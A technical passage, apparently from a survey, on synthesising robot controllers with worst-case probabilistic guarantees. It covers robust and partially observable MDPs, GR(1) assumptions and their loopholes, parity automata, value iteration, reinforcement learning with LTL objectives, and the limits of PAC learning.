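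Other priors give higher averages, which are sometimes misleading. If the robot is 99% sure that the floor has $\theta=0.1$, the best plan is to approach from the south twice. This plan succeeds with an average probability of about 0.98, but with a probability of only 0.19 if the floor slopes the other way.

The worst-case and average criteria converge as success becomes nearly certain. If every environment has a prior probability of at least 0.01 and a controller succeeds with an average probability of 0.9999, then it must succeed with probability at least 0.99 in each environment, because a larger failure probability in any of them would put the average below 0.9999. Bordais and Raskin use this argument to show that, for any prior that gives every environment a positive probability, a worst-case value of 1 is possible exactly when an average value of 1 is.

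Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deciding whether the value is 1 is PSPACE-complete, so the known methods can take exponential time as the number of environments grows. For any fixed number of environments, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Computing values below 1 is harder, since even approximating them is NP-hard with only two environments and no loops. Bordais and Raskin's method needs at most exponential memory, whereas earlier methods could need doubly exponential memory.

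### What the controller can see

In the models described so far, the controller always knows the current state. Real robots have to estimate it from cameras and other sensors, and an adversary can exploit whatever the sensors miss.

Suppose an attacker blocks one of two corridors, and the robot fails if it enters the blocked one. A robot that can see the block always succeeds, and one that cannot see it can guarantee a success probability of 0.5 by tossing a coin. If a sensor identifies the blocked corridor correctly with probability 0.8, the robot can guarantee 0.8 by following it. But if the sensor's accuracy is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.9, and the adversary chooses it, the robot can do no better than ignore the sensor and toss a coin, even if the sensor is in fact right 90% of the time.

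A partially observable MDP (POMDP) describes a controller that receives observations instead of the state itself. Robust POMDPs add uncertainty sets. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies robust POMDPs for a class of specifications that includes all of LTL. It assumes $(s,a)$-rectangular sets with finitely many corners, proves that these models are equivalent to stochastic games in which players see only part of the state, and transfers known results about the games to robust POMDPs.

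The results are discouraging. The table shows how hard some questions become when the adversary sees the whole state but the controller does not:

| Question | Controller sees the whole state | Controller sees part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Can it surely reach the depot? | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
| Can it almost surely reach the depot? | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
| Can it almost surely end up staying at the charger forever? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
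| Can it get arbitrarily close to probability 1 of reaching the depot? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| Can it avoid the hazard forever with probability at least 0.85? | No polynomial-time method known | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every model, however long it runs. The last row gives the basic question behind the maximin target, which is undecidable even for the simplest safety specification. Hiding part of the state from the adversary as well may raise the value, but the question stays undecidable.

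One of two ways around this is to set a deadline. Only finitely many observation histories are then possible, so finding the best controller is a finite calculation, though often a very large one. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* shows that the corresponding problem for rewards up to a deadline is decidable but PSPACE-hard.

The other option is to settle for a controller with a fixed, finite memory. If the adversary sees everything, the designer can compute the satisfaction probability that such a controller guarantees, but not how much more another controller could guarantee.

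With full observation, it often makes no difference whether the adversary must repeat its choice when the robot returns to a state. Suilen and colleagues report that under partial observation this requirement can change the value, even with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets. The designer then has to decide whether the unknown probabilities are really fixed.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) requires the adversary to use the same model throughout the run. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) examines how much harder it is to maximise reward before a deadline when the controller doesn't know which model applies. For general POMDPs, this uncertainty adds little difficulty in theory, because the problem is PSPACE-complete whether there is one candidate model or several.

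The increase is much larger for a controller that sees the whole state. The problem takes polynomial time with one model but is PSPACE-complete with several, because the controller can't see which model is the true one. For a robot with no sensors, having several models doesn't raise the complexity class, because the robot already couldn't observe the state. Bovy and colleagues also show that the problem is PSPACE-complete even if the designer knows exactly how the machine moves and is unsure only which sensor reading belongs to which state.

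### Assumptions and their loophole

Sometimes the adversary is too strong because it can refuse to do something that any normal environment would do. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has to keep visiting every room of a flat. An adversary can keep the doors shut forever, so the maximin satisfaction probability is 0. But the people who live there will open the doors from time to time, and the designer would like to use this fact.

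The usual method is to write a specification in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the controller:

$$\big(\Box\Diamond A_1\wedge\dots\wedge\Box\Diamond A_m\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\big(\Box\Diamond G_1\wedge\dots\wedge\Box\Diamond G_n\big).$$

Here $A_i$ means that door $i$ is open, and $G_j$ means that the robot is in room $j$. If every door opens again and again, the robot must visit every room again and again. Formulas of this kind, called GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1), are popular because they can be solved much faster than arbitrary LTL formulas.

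An implication is also true whenever its first half is false. The robot can therefore satisfy the formula by standing in a doorway so that the door can never open. Adding probabilities to the model can make this the preferred strategy. Suppose a robot that cleans properly has a 0.05 probability of getting permanently stuck under a sofa, while one that blocks a door never gets stuck. Cleaning properly guarantees a satisfaction probability of 0.95 and blocking guarantees 1, so a maximin controller blocks the door.

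Replacing "implies" with "and" does not help, because the value would be 0 again. The specification would then require the doors to keep opening, and the adversary could violate it by leaving them shut.

Existing software exploits the loophole. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe a maze with two rows of three cells. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and a moving obstacle is assumed to keep visiting the other two. Walls force both to pass through the two middle cells. The robot can do its job by waiting for the obstacle to pass, going through, and waiting again on the way back.

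The synthesis tool slugs produced a different strategy. When the obstacle moved to the upper row, the robot drove to the lower left corner and stayed there forever. The obstacle could no longer visit that corner, so the assumption was false and the formula was true. If the obstacle did not move at the start, the robot parked in the middle passage instead. The robot did not keep visiting its own two corners in either case.

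Majumdar and colleagues repair this by also requiring the controller's strategy to leave the environment, after every finite history, some way of fulfilling its assumptions. This rules out a robot that parks on the obstacle's corner but allows one that waits its turn. If the environment then fulfils its assumptions whenever it can, every run satisfies both the assumptions and the guarantees.

No LTL formula can express the extra condition, because an LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time. A run in which a door stays shut is the same whether the robot was blocking the door or nobody wanted to open it. Majumdar and colleagues therefore change the algorithm instead of the specification. In the worst case, the running time still grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

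The loophole exists only when the controller can influence whether the assumption holds. The attack-detection formula used by Bozkurt et al. also contains an implication, which requires the robot to finish its task if the attacker stops after being detected. The robot cannot make the attacker attack again, so it cannot falsify the assumption that the attacker has stopped.

### Learning which assumptions hold

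Even a robot that never blocks a door can satisfy the formula without doing much. If one door out of ten stays shut forever, the assumption is false, and the robot may stop visiting rooms altogether, including those it can still reach. Krishna and colleagues add that an adversary can make the assumption true and still prevent the robot from doing its job. It opens every door again and again, but only when the robot is far away, and shuts it when the robot tries to go through.

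They respond by restricting the environment. As long as the robot leaves the environment free to fulfil all its assumptions, the set of doors that keep opening must not depend on what the robot does. For any given robot strategy, there must also be some limit on how long each of these doors stays shut. The robot knows neither the set of doors nor the limits. These restrictions still allow many kinds of behaviour, but they exclude an adversary that times the doors to frustrate the robot.

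In the first of the method's two stages, before the robot starts, the software computes a strategy for every possible set of working doors. Each strategy achieves as many guarantees as possible with those doors and never prevents the other doors from opening. Ten doors require 1,024 strategies.

During the run, a monitor for each door estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, whether the door will keep opening. No finite observation can settle this, since a door that has been shut for a year may open tomorrow. If the time between openings is bounded, the estimate tends to 1 for a door that keeps opening and to 0 for one that does not. At each step, the robot picks a strategy from the library at random, giving more weight to those that fit the estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the robot settles on the strategy for the doors that actually keep opening.

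They explain the benefit with a game of matching pennies. In each round, the controller shows heads or tails, and the environment then shows either side of its own coin or sits the round out. The controller wants infinitely many matches on heads and infinitely many on tails, assuming that the environment shows both sides infinitely often. A standard winning strategy is to show heads until the environment does, then tails until the environment does, and keep alternating this way. If the environment stops showing heads, the controller ends up showing heads forever without another match. It still wins, because the environment has violated the assumption. The adaptive controller learns that only tails still comes up and keeps showing tails, so it keeps getting matches.

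A simpler strategy also works in theory. The controller can alternate between heads and tails in phases that last one round, two rounds, three rounds and so on. Eventually the phases are long enough to produce matches on any side that the environment keeps showing. But half of the phases produce no matches if only one side comes up, and the waits between matches grow without limit.

Computing the library takes time that grows exponentially with the number of assumptions and guarantees. Combining the earlier ways of dealing with blocking and broken assumptions takes doubly exponential time. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, the adaptive method finished on problems where the combined method ran out of time. The robot may in theory need exponentially many steps to identify the right assumptions, but it never needed more than a few hundred in the tests.

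These results concern long-run behaviour in games without chance. A controller that makes mistakes while learning can still satisfy "keep visiting every room", but a single mistake is enough to violate "never enter the hazard", so the designer has to enforce that requirement separately from the start.

The restriction on the environment also matters more where there may be an attacker. Someone who watches the robot and shuts a door whenever it approaches violates the restriction, so the proof of convergence no longer applies. The adaptive method suits a flat whose residents have habits of their own, but the designer of a controller for a building with an intruder still needs a guarantee that covers doors opening and shutting in response to the robot.

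## Computing and learning the worst-case probability

Once a designer has settled the specification and the adversary's powers, they still need to find the worst-case probability and a controller that attains it. If the transition probabilities are known, software can calculate both. It translates the formula into a parity automaton, combines the automaton with the game, finds the states where the outcome is already certain, and computes the probabilities for the rest. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the controller has to learn by trial and error, and the available guarantees are weaker.

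### From a formula to an automaton

Small parity automata, which accept a run if the largest recurring colour is odd, are enough for the specifications used so far:

| Specification | Automaton states, with their colours |
|---|---|
| $\Box\neg\text{hazard}\wedge\Diamond\,\text{depot}$ | still delivering (0), delivered (1), failed (0) |
| $\Box\Diamond\,\text{charger}$ | at the charger (1), elsewhere (0) |
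| $\Diamond\Box\,\text{charger}$ | at the charger (1), elsewhere (2) |

The last two automata differ in a single colour. A robot that keeps leaving the charger and returning visits both states infinitely often. The largest recurring colour is 1 under the second specification, so the robot succeeds, but 2 under the third, so it fails.

The controller uses the automaton's current state as its memory, so the automaton has to be deterministic, meaning that the run so far fixes that state. This can make the automaton enormous. Suppose a robot scans parcels, each with a code of $n$ bits, and then receives an order for one code. The specification requires the robot to have scanned the ordered parcel earlier. An LTL formula can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit, and its length grows roughly with $n^2$. But the automaton's state has to record which of the $2^n$ possible codes the robot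 has scanned, because for any two different sets of scanned codes, some order meets the specification with one set and violates it with the other. The automaton therefore needs at least $2^{2^n}$ states, which is about 4.3 billion for five-bit codes and $1.8\times10^{19}$ for six-bit codes.

Formulas in robotics usually produce much smaller automata. Bozkurt and colleagues translated four robot tasks, each with six to twelve temporal operators, into automata with two to nine states and four or five colours.

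### The product game

Each state of the product game pairs a state of the original game with a state of the automaton. When the robot moves, the automaton reads the labels of the robot's state and moves too. A game with 400 states and an automaton with four give a product with at most 1,600 states. The value doesn't change, because every run of the game corresponds to exactly one run of the product.

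The adversary can also use the automaton's memory, and sometimes needs to. In the charging-station game described earlier, suppose the robot succeeds if it eventually charges forever, or if it eventually works forever while returning to the charger again and again. Whenever the robot is at the charger, the adversary can switch it off, which stops it working, or push it into the workspace, where it cannot charge. If the adversary always does the same thing, the robot succeeds, because always switching it off leaves it charging forever and always pushing it leaves it working forever with regular visits to the charger. Bozkurt and colleagues show that the adversary wins by alternating between the two. The automaton's state shows which interruption came last, so a fixed table of actions can alternate in the product game but not in the original game.

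### Value iteration on a small game

The software next looks for product states from which one side can win with probability 1. In a delivery task these include the depot (value 1) and the hazard (value 0). The simplest way to calculate the probability for each of the other states is value iteration.

A constructed game has four states: a corridor, a junction, a depot and a hazard. In the corridor, the robot can drive to the junction or take a short cut, which leads to the depot or the hazard with probability 0.5 each. At the junction, the adversary can leave the way clear or block it. If the way is clear, the robot reaches the depot with probability 0.90 and the hazard with probability 0.10. If it is blocked, the robot returns to the corridor with probability 0.80, reaches the depot with probability 0.15, and reaches the hazard with probability 0.05.

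Let $C$ and $J$ be the current estimates for the corridor and the junction. In each round the software updates them as follows:

$$J\leftarrow\min(0.15+0.80\,C,\;0.90),\qquad C\leftarrow\max(0.50,\;J).$$

The adversary picks the smaller number and the robot the larger one. Starting from $C=0$ gives lower bounds on the value, and starting from $C=1$ gives upper bounds:

| Round | Lower $J$ | Lower $C$ | Upper $J$ | Upper $C$ |
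|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| 4 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.827 | 0.827 |

In the lower calculation, the short cut looks better in the first round and the junction looks better in every later round. Both bounds approach 0.75, the solution of $C=0.15+0.80\,C$. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth each round and falls below 0.01 after 18 rounds.

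Calculating only the lower bounds and stopping when they hardly change gives no assurance that the answer is close, as Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026) warn in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*. Suppose a block sends the robot back with probability 0.999, on to the depot with probability 0.00075, and into the hazard with probability 0.00025. The value is still 0.75, but the lower bound for the corridor rises only from 0.50000 to 0.50025 in the second round. Software that stops when the change is below 0.001 would report about 0.50. Calculating the upper bounds as well would show that the calculation has barely started. The gap between the bounds takes about 3,700 rounds to narrow to 0.01.

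### Loops

A harder problem arises if a block always sends the robot back to the corridor. The updates become $J\leftarrow\min(C,0.90)$ and $C\leftarrow\max(0.50,J)$. Both equations hold whenever $C$ and $J$ share the same value between 0.50 and 0.90. The lower bounds stop at 0.50 and the upper bounds at 0.90, however long the software runs.

The correct value depends on the specification. If the robot has to reach the depot, the adversary can block it forever, so the robot should take the short cut, and the value is 0.50. If the robot only has to avoid the hazard, being blocked forever satisfies the specification. The adversary does better to let the robot through, since it may then enter the hazard, and the value is 0.90. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the colours of the looping states differ. The value is the lowest solution of the equations for the first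 specification and the highest for the second, but in general it can be neither.

Phalakarn and Hasuo give what they describe as the first value iteration with two-sided bounds for stochastic parity games. In each round, the algorithm restricts both sides to the actions that currently look best and searches for groups of states that the restricted play never leaves. It then checks which side would win if play stayed there forever. The other side has to leave to avoid losing, so the value of its best exit limits the value of the group. In the delivery task, the robot would lose by staying, and its best exit is the short cut, so the upper bound drops from 0.90 to 0.50. In the hazard task, the adversary would lose by staying, and its best exit is worth 0.90, so the lower bound rises to 0.90.

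Phalakarn and Hasuo prove that their bounds always converge to the value. On their six-state example, the bounds meet after three rounds, but they report no running times on larger games.

### Improving a strategy step by step

Strategy improvement, also called strategy iteration, works with complete strategies. It starts with any controller, calculates the adversary's best reply, and then changes the controller's action wherever another now looks better.

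In the first version of the corridor game, suppose the robot starts with the short cut, which guarantees a success probability of 0.50. At the junction, the adversary's best reply is to block, which leaves the robot with a probability of $0.15+0.80\times0.50=0.55$. This is higher than 0.50, so the robot switches to the junction. The adversary still blocks against this new strategy, and the robot succeeds with probability 0.75. The short cut is now worse, so the calculation ends with the exact value after evaluating two strategies.

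Each evaluation takes a lot of computation because finding the best reply means solving an MDP. Phalakarn and Hasuo report that the developers of an earlier tool found that solving MDPs took more than half of its running time.

Loops can also keep the software from finding the best strategy. If a block always sends the robot back and the robot only has to avoid the hazard, software that starts with the short cut never switches away from it. The adversary's reply gives the junction a value of 0.50, the same as the short cut, so no single change of action looks like an improvement, even though driving to the junction every time would guarantee 0.90. The software therefore also has to check groups of states with equal value. If the controller would win with probability 1 whenever the adversary kept the run inside a group, and leaving would raise the controller's probability of winning, the controller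 should switch to the strategy that wins inside the group.

### How hard the games are

The automaton built in the first stage can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as with the parcel codes, and in the second stage the software has to solve a game of that size. Most complexity results cover only the second stage and give its running time as a function of the game's size.

For turn-based games, the standard problem is the simple stochastic game, in which the controller only has to reach a target. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, convert any stochastic parity game into a simple stochastic game of polynomial size by replacing the colours with extra states and transitions. Earlier translations went through several intermediate kinds of game. Given this reduction, a fast algorithm for simple stochastic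 games would also handle LTL specifications once they have been translated into automata.

A table of actions can serve as a short proof of whether the value is at least 0.85. The table is for the controller if the answer is yes and for the adversary if it is no. Solving the MDP that remains once those actions are fixed checks the table in polynomial time, so the problem is in both NP and coNP. Checking a table is fast, but experts have not accepted any published polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

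The best general result is from *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026), which gives a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games, and therefore for turn-based stochastic parity games. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than every polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

The list of values is a fixed point of the update rule, so applying the rule leaves it unchanged. With a slight discount added, each update brings any two lists of estimates closer together, so there is only one fixed point and repeated updates converge to it. Convergence can be very slow, as with the block that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Each additional 9 in that probability adds one digit to the problem's description but multiplies the number of updates needed by about ten.

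Soleymani and Farina's algorithm instead keeps an interval of possible values for every state. In each round it cuts an eighth off one end of every interval without excluding the fixed point. To decide which end is safe to cut, it solves two smaller problems, each with about half of the states, and combines their solutions into a weak test. This test is reliable only when the true value is extremely close to an end of the interval. The algorithm therefore uses boosting, a machine learning technique, to combine many such tests by majority vote into one that is reliable enough for the cut.

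For $d$ states and inputs of moderate precision, the running time is at most $\exp(O(\log^3 d))$. The best earlier bound for this fixed-point problem was $\exp(O(\sqrt d\,\log^2 d))$. The improvement matters most for very large games. With the hidden constants set to 1 and base 2 used throughout, the new bound is about $2^{990}$ for 1,000 states, hardly better than $2^{1000}$, and about $2^{7900}$ for a million states, compared with $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. Engineers will probably keep using value iteration and strategy improvement, which have worse bounds but often finish quickly.

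OpenAI released related preprints in the same month. According to Soleymani and Farina, these include quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, with and without chance, in which the players compete over a long-run average. The algorithms require that raising the estimate for one state never lowers the updated estimate for another, a feature of games that Soleymani and Farina do not need.

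Soleymani and Farina called the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm a central open problem. A month later, *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) still described it as open for simple stochastic games.

Asadi and Chatterjee study games in which both sides move at the same time. In the snowball game, a runner who wanted to win with probability 0.999 had to run with probability 0.001 in each round. Other games require much smaller probabilities, some of which take exponentially many digits to write in full. Software therefore cannot always check a good strategy by writing out its probabilities. Asadi and Chatterjee nevertheless prove that approximate values have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Earlier results needed a more powerful checker. Deciding whether the exact value reaches a threshold is harder, at least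 as hard as deciding whether a number is positive given only a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications that produces it.

### Exact values for robust MDPs

A robust MDP with flat-sided uncertainty sets is equivalent to a turn-based game in which the adversary picks a corner of each set. The difficulty is that a set can have very many corners. If an action has ten possible outcomes, each with an estimated probability of 0.10 that may be off by up to 0.02, then at each corner five of the probabilities are 0.12 and the other five are 0.08, which gives 252 corners. A similar set with twenty outcomes has 184,756 corners, although twenty pairs of upper and lower limits are enough to describe it.

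Asadi and colleagues avoid listing the corners. Their algorithm is a form of strategy improvement that works directly with the inequalities. For a fixed controller, it first finds the groups of states in which the adversary can keep the run forever and make it fail. To do so, it looks at the largest colour in each group that the adversary can hold the run in. If that colour is even, the whole group is lost. If it is odd, the algorithm removes the states with that colour and searches the remainder for smaller groups. (Asadi and colleagues use the opposite convention, with even colours winning.)

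The controller's failure probability is then the highest probability with which the adversary can steer the run into a lost group. The algorithm finds it with a linear program, which can be pictured as a unit of water flowing through the system from the starting state. At each state, the adversary decides how the water divides, within the limits of the uncertainty set, and tries to send as much as possible to the lost groups. This computation takes polynomial time. The algorithm then improves the controller, if necessary by the group-switching step that the hazard-avoiding robot needed, and repeats until nothing changes.

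The number of repetitions is exponential in the worst case, but it stayed well below that limit in the experiments. Robust MDPs include turn-based stochastic parity games as a special case, so a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs would also settle the open problem of whether these games can be solved in polynomial time.

Asadi and colleagues compared their algorithm with the method that lists all the corners, giving each two minutes per problem:

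| Benchmark | Possible next states per action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs (Garnet) | Grows with the square root of the problem size | New algorithm faster |
| Warehouse stock control | Grows with the square root of the problem size | New algorithm faster, solving up to about 1,200 states |
| Grid with holes (Frozen Lake) | At most 3 | Listing corners about 10 times faster, solving over 10,000 states |

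On the first two benchmarks, the corner method ran out of time at a few hundred states. On the largest problems it could solve, the new algorithm was roughly 10 to 100 times faster. Grid robots in this literature usually have only a few possible next positions, as in Frozen Lake, so the corner method may be the better choice for them.

### Turning colours into rewards

All of these methods need the transition probabilities, or at least sets that contain them. In the 2024 version of their work, however, Bozkurt and colleagues turn the colours into rewards and discount factors, so the controller can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning in a game with unknown probabilities.

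Let the colours be $0,1,\dots,\kappa-1$, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number. In a state with colour $c$, the reward and the discount factor are

$$R=\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{\kappa-c}&\text{if } c \text{ is odd}\\ 0&\text{if } c\text{ is even}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \gamma=1-\varepsilon^{\kappa-c}.$$

The discount factor can be read as the probability that the run continues. At each step the run stops with probability $\varepsilon^{\kappa-c}$, and the controller receives a reward of 1 if the run stops on an odd colour and 0 if it stops on an even one. The expected return therefore equals the probability of stopping on an odd colour.

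With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and three colours, the run stops with probability 0.01 at each visit to colour 2, 0.0001 at each visit to colour 1 and 0.000001 at each visit to colour 0. A robot that alternates between colours 1 and 0 satisfies the specification, and its return is about 0.99 because its run almost always stops on colour 1. A robot that alternates between colours 2 and 1 violates the specification and has a return of about 0.01. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the return tends to the satisfaction probability as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0, for every pair of fixed tables of actions in the product game.

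The next step is to apply minimax-Q, a learning algorithm that keeps an estimate for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. For the next state, it uses the highest estimate over the available actions if the controller moves next and the lowest if the adversary does. Training covers both sides, so the designer needs a simulator or test site where the learner can also try the adversary's actions.

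For small enough $\varepsilon$, minimax-Q converges to a controller with the highest worst-case satisfaction probability. The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Suppose the specification is $\Box\Diamond\,\text{charger}$ and one controller reliably brings the robot to the charger once every 1,000 steps. With two colours and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the run is much more likely to stop between visits than at the charger, so this controller scores only about 0.1 although it always satisfies the specification. Under a second controller, the robot breaks down at the start with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the charger every other step. This controller scores about 0.5, so training would select it. With $\varepsilon=0.00001$, the first controller scores about 0.99, so training would select that one instead.

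Reducing $\varepsilon$ slows learning, and so does adding colours. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and seven colours, the discount factor for colour 0 is $1-10^{-14}$. A run that stayed on that colour would continue for $10^{14}$ steps on average, which would take more than 3,000 years at 1,000 steps per second. In single-precision arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, this discount factor rounds to exactly 1.

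Bozkurt and colleagues therefore introduce colours only as they become necessary during the run. They give the product game several levels, the first few of which treat all large colours as the same. Each time the run meets a colour that is too large for its level, it moves up with a small probability to a level that includes that colour. A run that keeps meeting the colour is certain to move up eventually. One that meets it only a few times probably stays on a lower level, where the discount factors are easier to learn with. A further variant uses only three discount factors, however many colours there are. It gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability in the limit of small $\varepsilon$, but it can fail to find the best controller.

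### Grid and robot-arm tests

The first tests used three small grids in which the adversary could deflect the robot sideways. The robot had to avoid a danger zone and either park at a charger, or stay in the workspace while repeatedly visiting a charger and another cell. Bozkurt and colleagues did not give the learner the true probabilities, but used them in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the most damaging adversary for each learned controller and the controller's exact guarantee.

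All three methods learned the easiest grid. On the second, the basic method needed about 100 million steps, and the two refinements needed fewer. An earlier method by Hahn and colleagues had not succeeded after a billion steps, because the probability of a positive reward was only $10^{-8}$. On the third grid, the version that adds colours when needed did best. The three-discount variant failed there because the robot had to be ready for two different odd colours, depending on where the adversary pushed it.

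In a larger grid, the adversary could move a danger zone into the robot's path, which limited the maximin satisfaction probability to 0.9. The method that adds colours when needed learned a controller with a probability close to this limit. The basic method reached about 0.5, and the other two methods learned nothing useful from the same starting cell.

The simulated robot arm had continuous positions. In one task it had to touch a green ball and a blue ball repeatedly, stay between them, and never touch a red ball, which the adversary could move. The version that adds colours when needed reached the best achievable performance, while the basic method learned no reasonable strategy.

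The evidence for the arm is weaker than for the grids. A model checker cannot handle this simulation, so Bozkurt and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. An episode counted as a success if the arm spent more than 20% of the second half visiting the balls and never touched the red one. If the arm had a small risk of touching the red ball at every step, few of these episodes would fail, but an endless run would be certain to fail.

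They also designed the adversary for these episodes by hand and describe it as optimal. If a more damaging adversary exists, the arm's true guarantee is lower than the measured success rate.

### Why no fixed number of trials is enough

Minimax-Q converges eventually, but this does not guarantee a good controller after a million steps. Learning theorists ask for a stronger guarantee, that an algorithm be probably approximately correct (PAC). With high probability, a PAC algorithm finds a nearly optimal controller within a number of steps known in advance. That number may depend on the size of the problem and the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the unknown probabilities.

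No algorithm can achieve this for all LTL specifications, even without an adversary. Suppose a robot has to stay out of a hazard forever and can park in a bay or on a ramp. The floor of the bay gives way immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise holds forever. On the ramp, the robot either never slips or slips into the hazard with some tiny probability at each step, and it is unknown which. Parking on the ramp satisfies the specification with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

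Suppose the algorithm may use a million steps. If the probability of slipping is $10^{-8}$, the robot will see no slip in those steps with probability 0.99, so it almost always collects the same data on both kinds of ramp. If the algorithm then chooses the ramp and the robot can slip, it gets 0 when the bay would have given 0.5. If it chooses the bay and the robot cannot slip, it gets 0.5 when the ramp would have given 1. Either choice is 0.5 below the best in one of the two cases. A billion steps would not help, because the probability of slipping could be $10^{-11}$.

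The same problem arises for "eventually reach the depot" when a door might never open. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2021 that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if its truth can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. Alur and colleagues published a similar impossibility result that year.

The argument does not apply to formulas with a deadline, because small errors have little time to add up. A finite number of trials can therefore estimate the probabilities accurately enough.

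### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

One can also keep the endless specification and assume more about the environment. Suppose the designer knows that any possible slip has a probability of at least 0.001 per step. After 4,603 steps on the ramp without a slip, the designer can conclude with 99% confidence that it is safe. Bozkurt and colleagues note that their result suggests a PAC algorithm based on such a minimum probability, but that it could be arbitrarily slow. If the minimum were $10^{-8}$, the robot would need about 460 million steps to reach the same conclusion about a single ramp.

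Knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, is less useful. For example, a robot on a ramp might slide to the depot or into the hazard, each with a tiny probability. Its chance of success depends on the ratio of those probabilities, and it learns nothing about that ratio if it never slides. Bozkurt and colleagues describe Wen and Topcu's earlier PAC method for games, which assumes the designer knows the possible transitions and handles only specifications with a simpler kind of automaton. Another method handles only the goal of reaching a target.

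*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) covers games in which two players move at the same time and their aims may differ without being directly opposed. Its algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. It keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities for each state and pair of actions, and these sets shrink as data comes in. It explores by solving a robust MDP whose goal is to reach the least-explored parts of the game, and stops when the sets are small enough for the resulting strategies to be reliable.

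This applies to the maximin target because directly opposed aims are a special case. Suppose the controller gains 1 and the adversary loses 1 if the controller succeeds by some deadline. If neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its strategy, the controller's strategy guarantees a satisfaction probability within $2\varepsilon$ of the value. The controller's probability of success under the two current strategies is at most $\varepsilon$ below the value, and the adversary can lower it by at most another $\varepsilon$.

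He and Parker assume that the possible transitions are known and that the learner can reach every relevant combination of state and actions with at least some probability $p$ in each run. For runs of length $H$, with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ pairs of actions and rewards of at most 1, the number of runs needed is then at most about

$$\frac{H^4\,|S|^2\,|A|}{p\,\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Doubling the length of the runs multiplies this bound by 16. With 50 states, four pairs of actions, runs of 100 steps, $p=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it comes to $10^{16}$ runs. The bound covers the worst case, so many games should need far fewer, but it is too large to serve as a practical test plan for a game of even this size.

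The learner also has to control both players during training, as in the work of Bozkurt and colleagues. The guarantee covers only reaching a target and accumulating reward, not tasks such as patrolling forever.

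## When the guaranteed probability is zero or favours unwanted behaviour

The maximin satisfaction probability can be useless to a designer even when it is known exactly. In some problems every controller has a guaranteed probability of 0, so a robot that never leaves its charger counts as optimal. In others the maximin probability is positive, but the controller that attains it does something nobody wanted.

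### Failure at every step

Suppose a robot slips into the hazard with probability $p > 0$ at each step, whatever it does. It stays safe for $n$ steps with probability $(1-p)^n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. The specification $\Box\neg\text{hazard}$ therefore has probability 0 under every controller, even without an adversary. All controllers are then equally optimal, and software that looks for an optimal one may return any of them.

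Other measures do distinguish a careful robot from a careless one:

| Measure | Slip rate 0.0001 | Slip rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying safe forever | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps | 0.905 | 0.00004 |
| Discounted safety score (discount factor 0.999) | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Average number of steps until failure | 10,000 | 100 |

The simplest fix is to bound the horizon. Gracia and Lahijanian, for example, maximise the probability of completing a task safely within $T$ steps. They write the task in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs.

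A bounded horizon also makes it possible to prove useful guarantees without calculating the exact probability. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives such guarantees for systems controlled by neural networks. One of its methods is to find a danger score whose expected value rises by at most a constant $c$ per step. If the score is never negative and is at least 1 in every hazardous state, the probability of entering the hazard within $T$ steps is at most the starting score plus $cT$. With a starting score of 0.01 and $c=0.00005$, the system stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.94.

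The designer's choice of $T$ can change the robot's behaviour. If $T$ is 1,000, nothing discourages the robot from driving onto a ramp at step 995 and sliding into the hazard ten steps later. Requiring it to be back at its charger at step 1,000 would prevent this.

Formulas for repeating tasks also lose their intended meaning on a finite run. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that $\Box\Diamond\,\text{charger}$ and $\Diamond\Box\,\text{charger}$ both mean, on such a run, that the robot is at the charger at the last step. A designer who wants regular visits has to write a more specific requirement, such as "visit the charger at least once every 50 steps".

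### Comparing controllers on all long horizons

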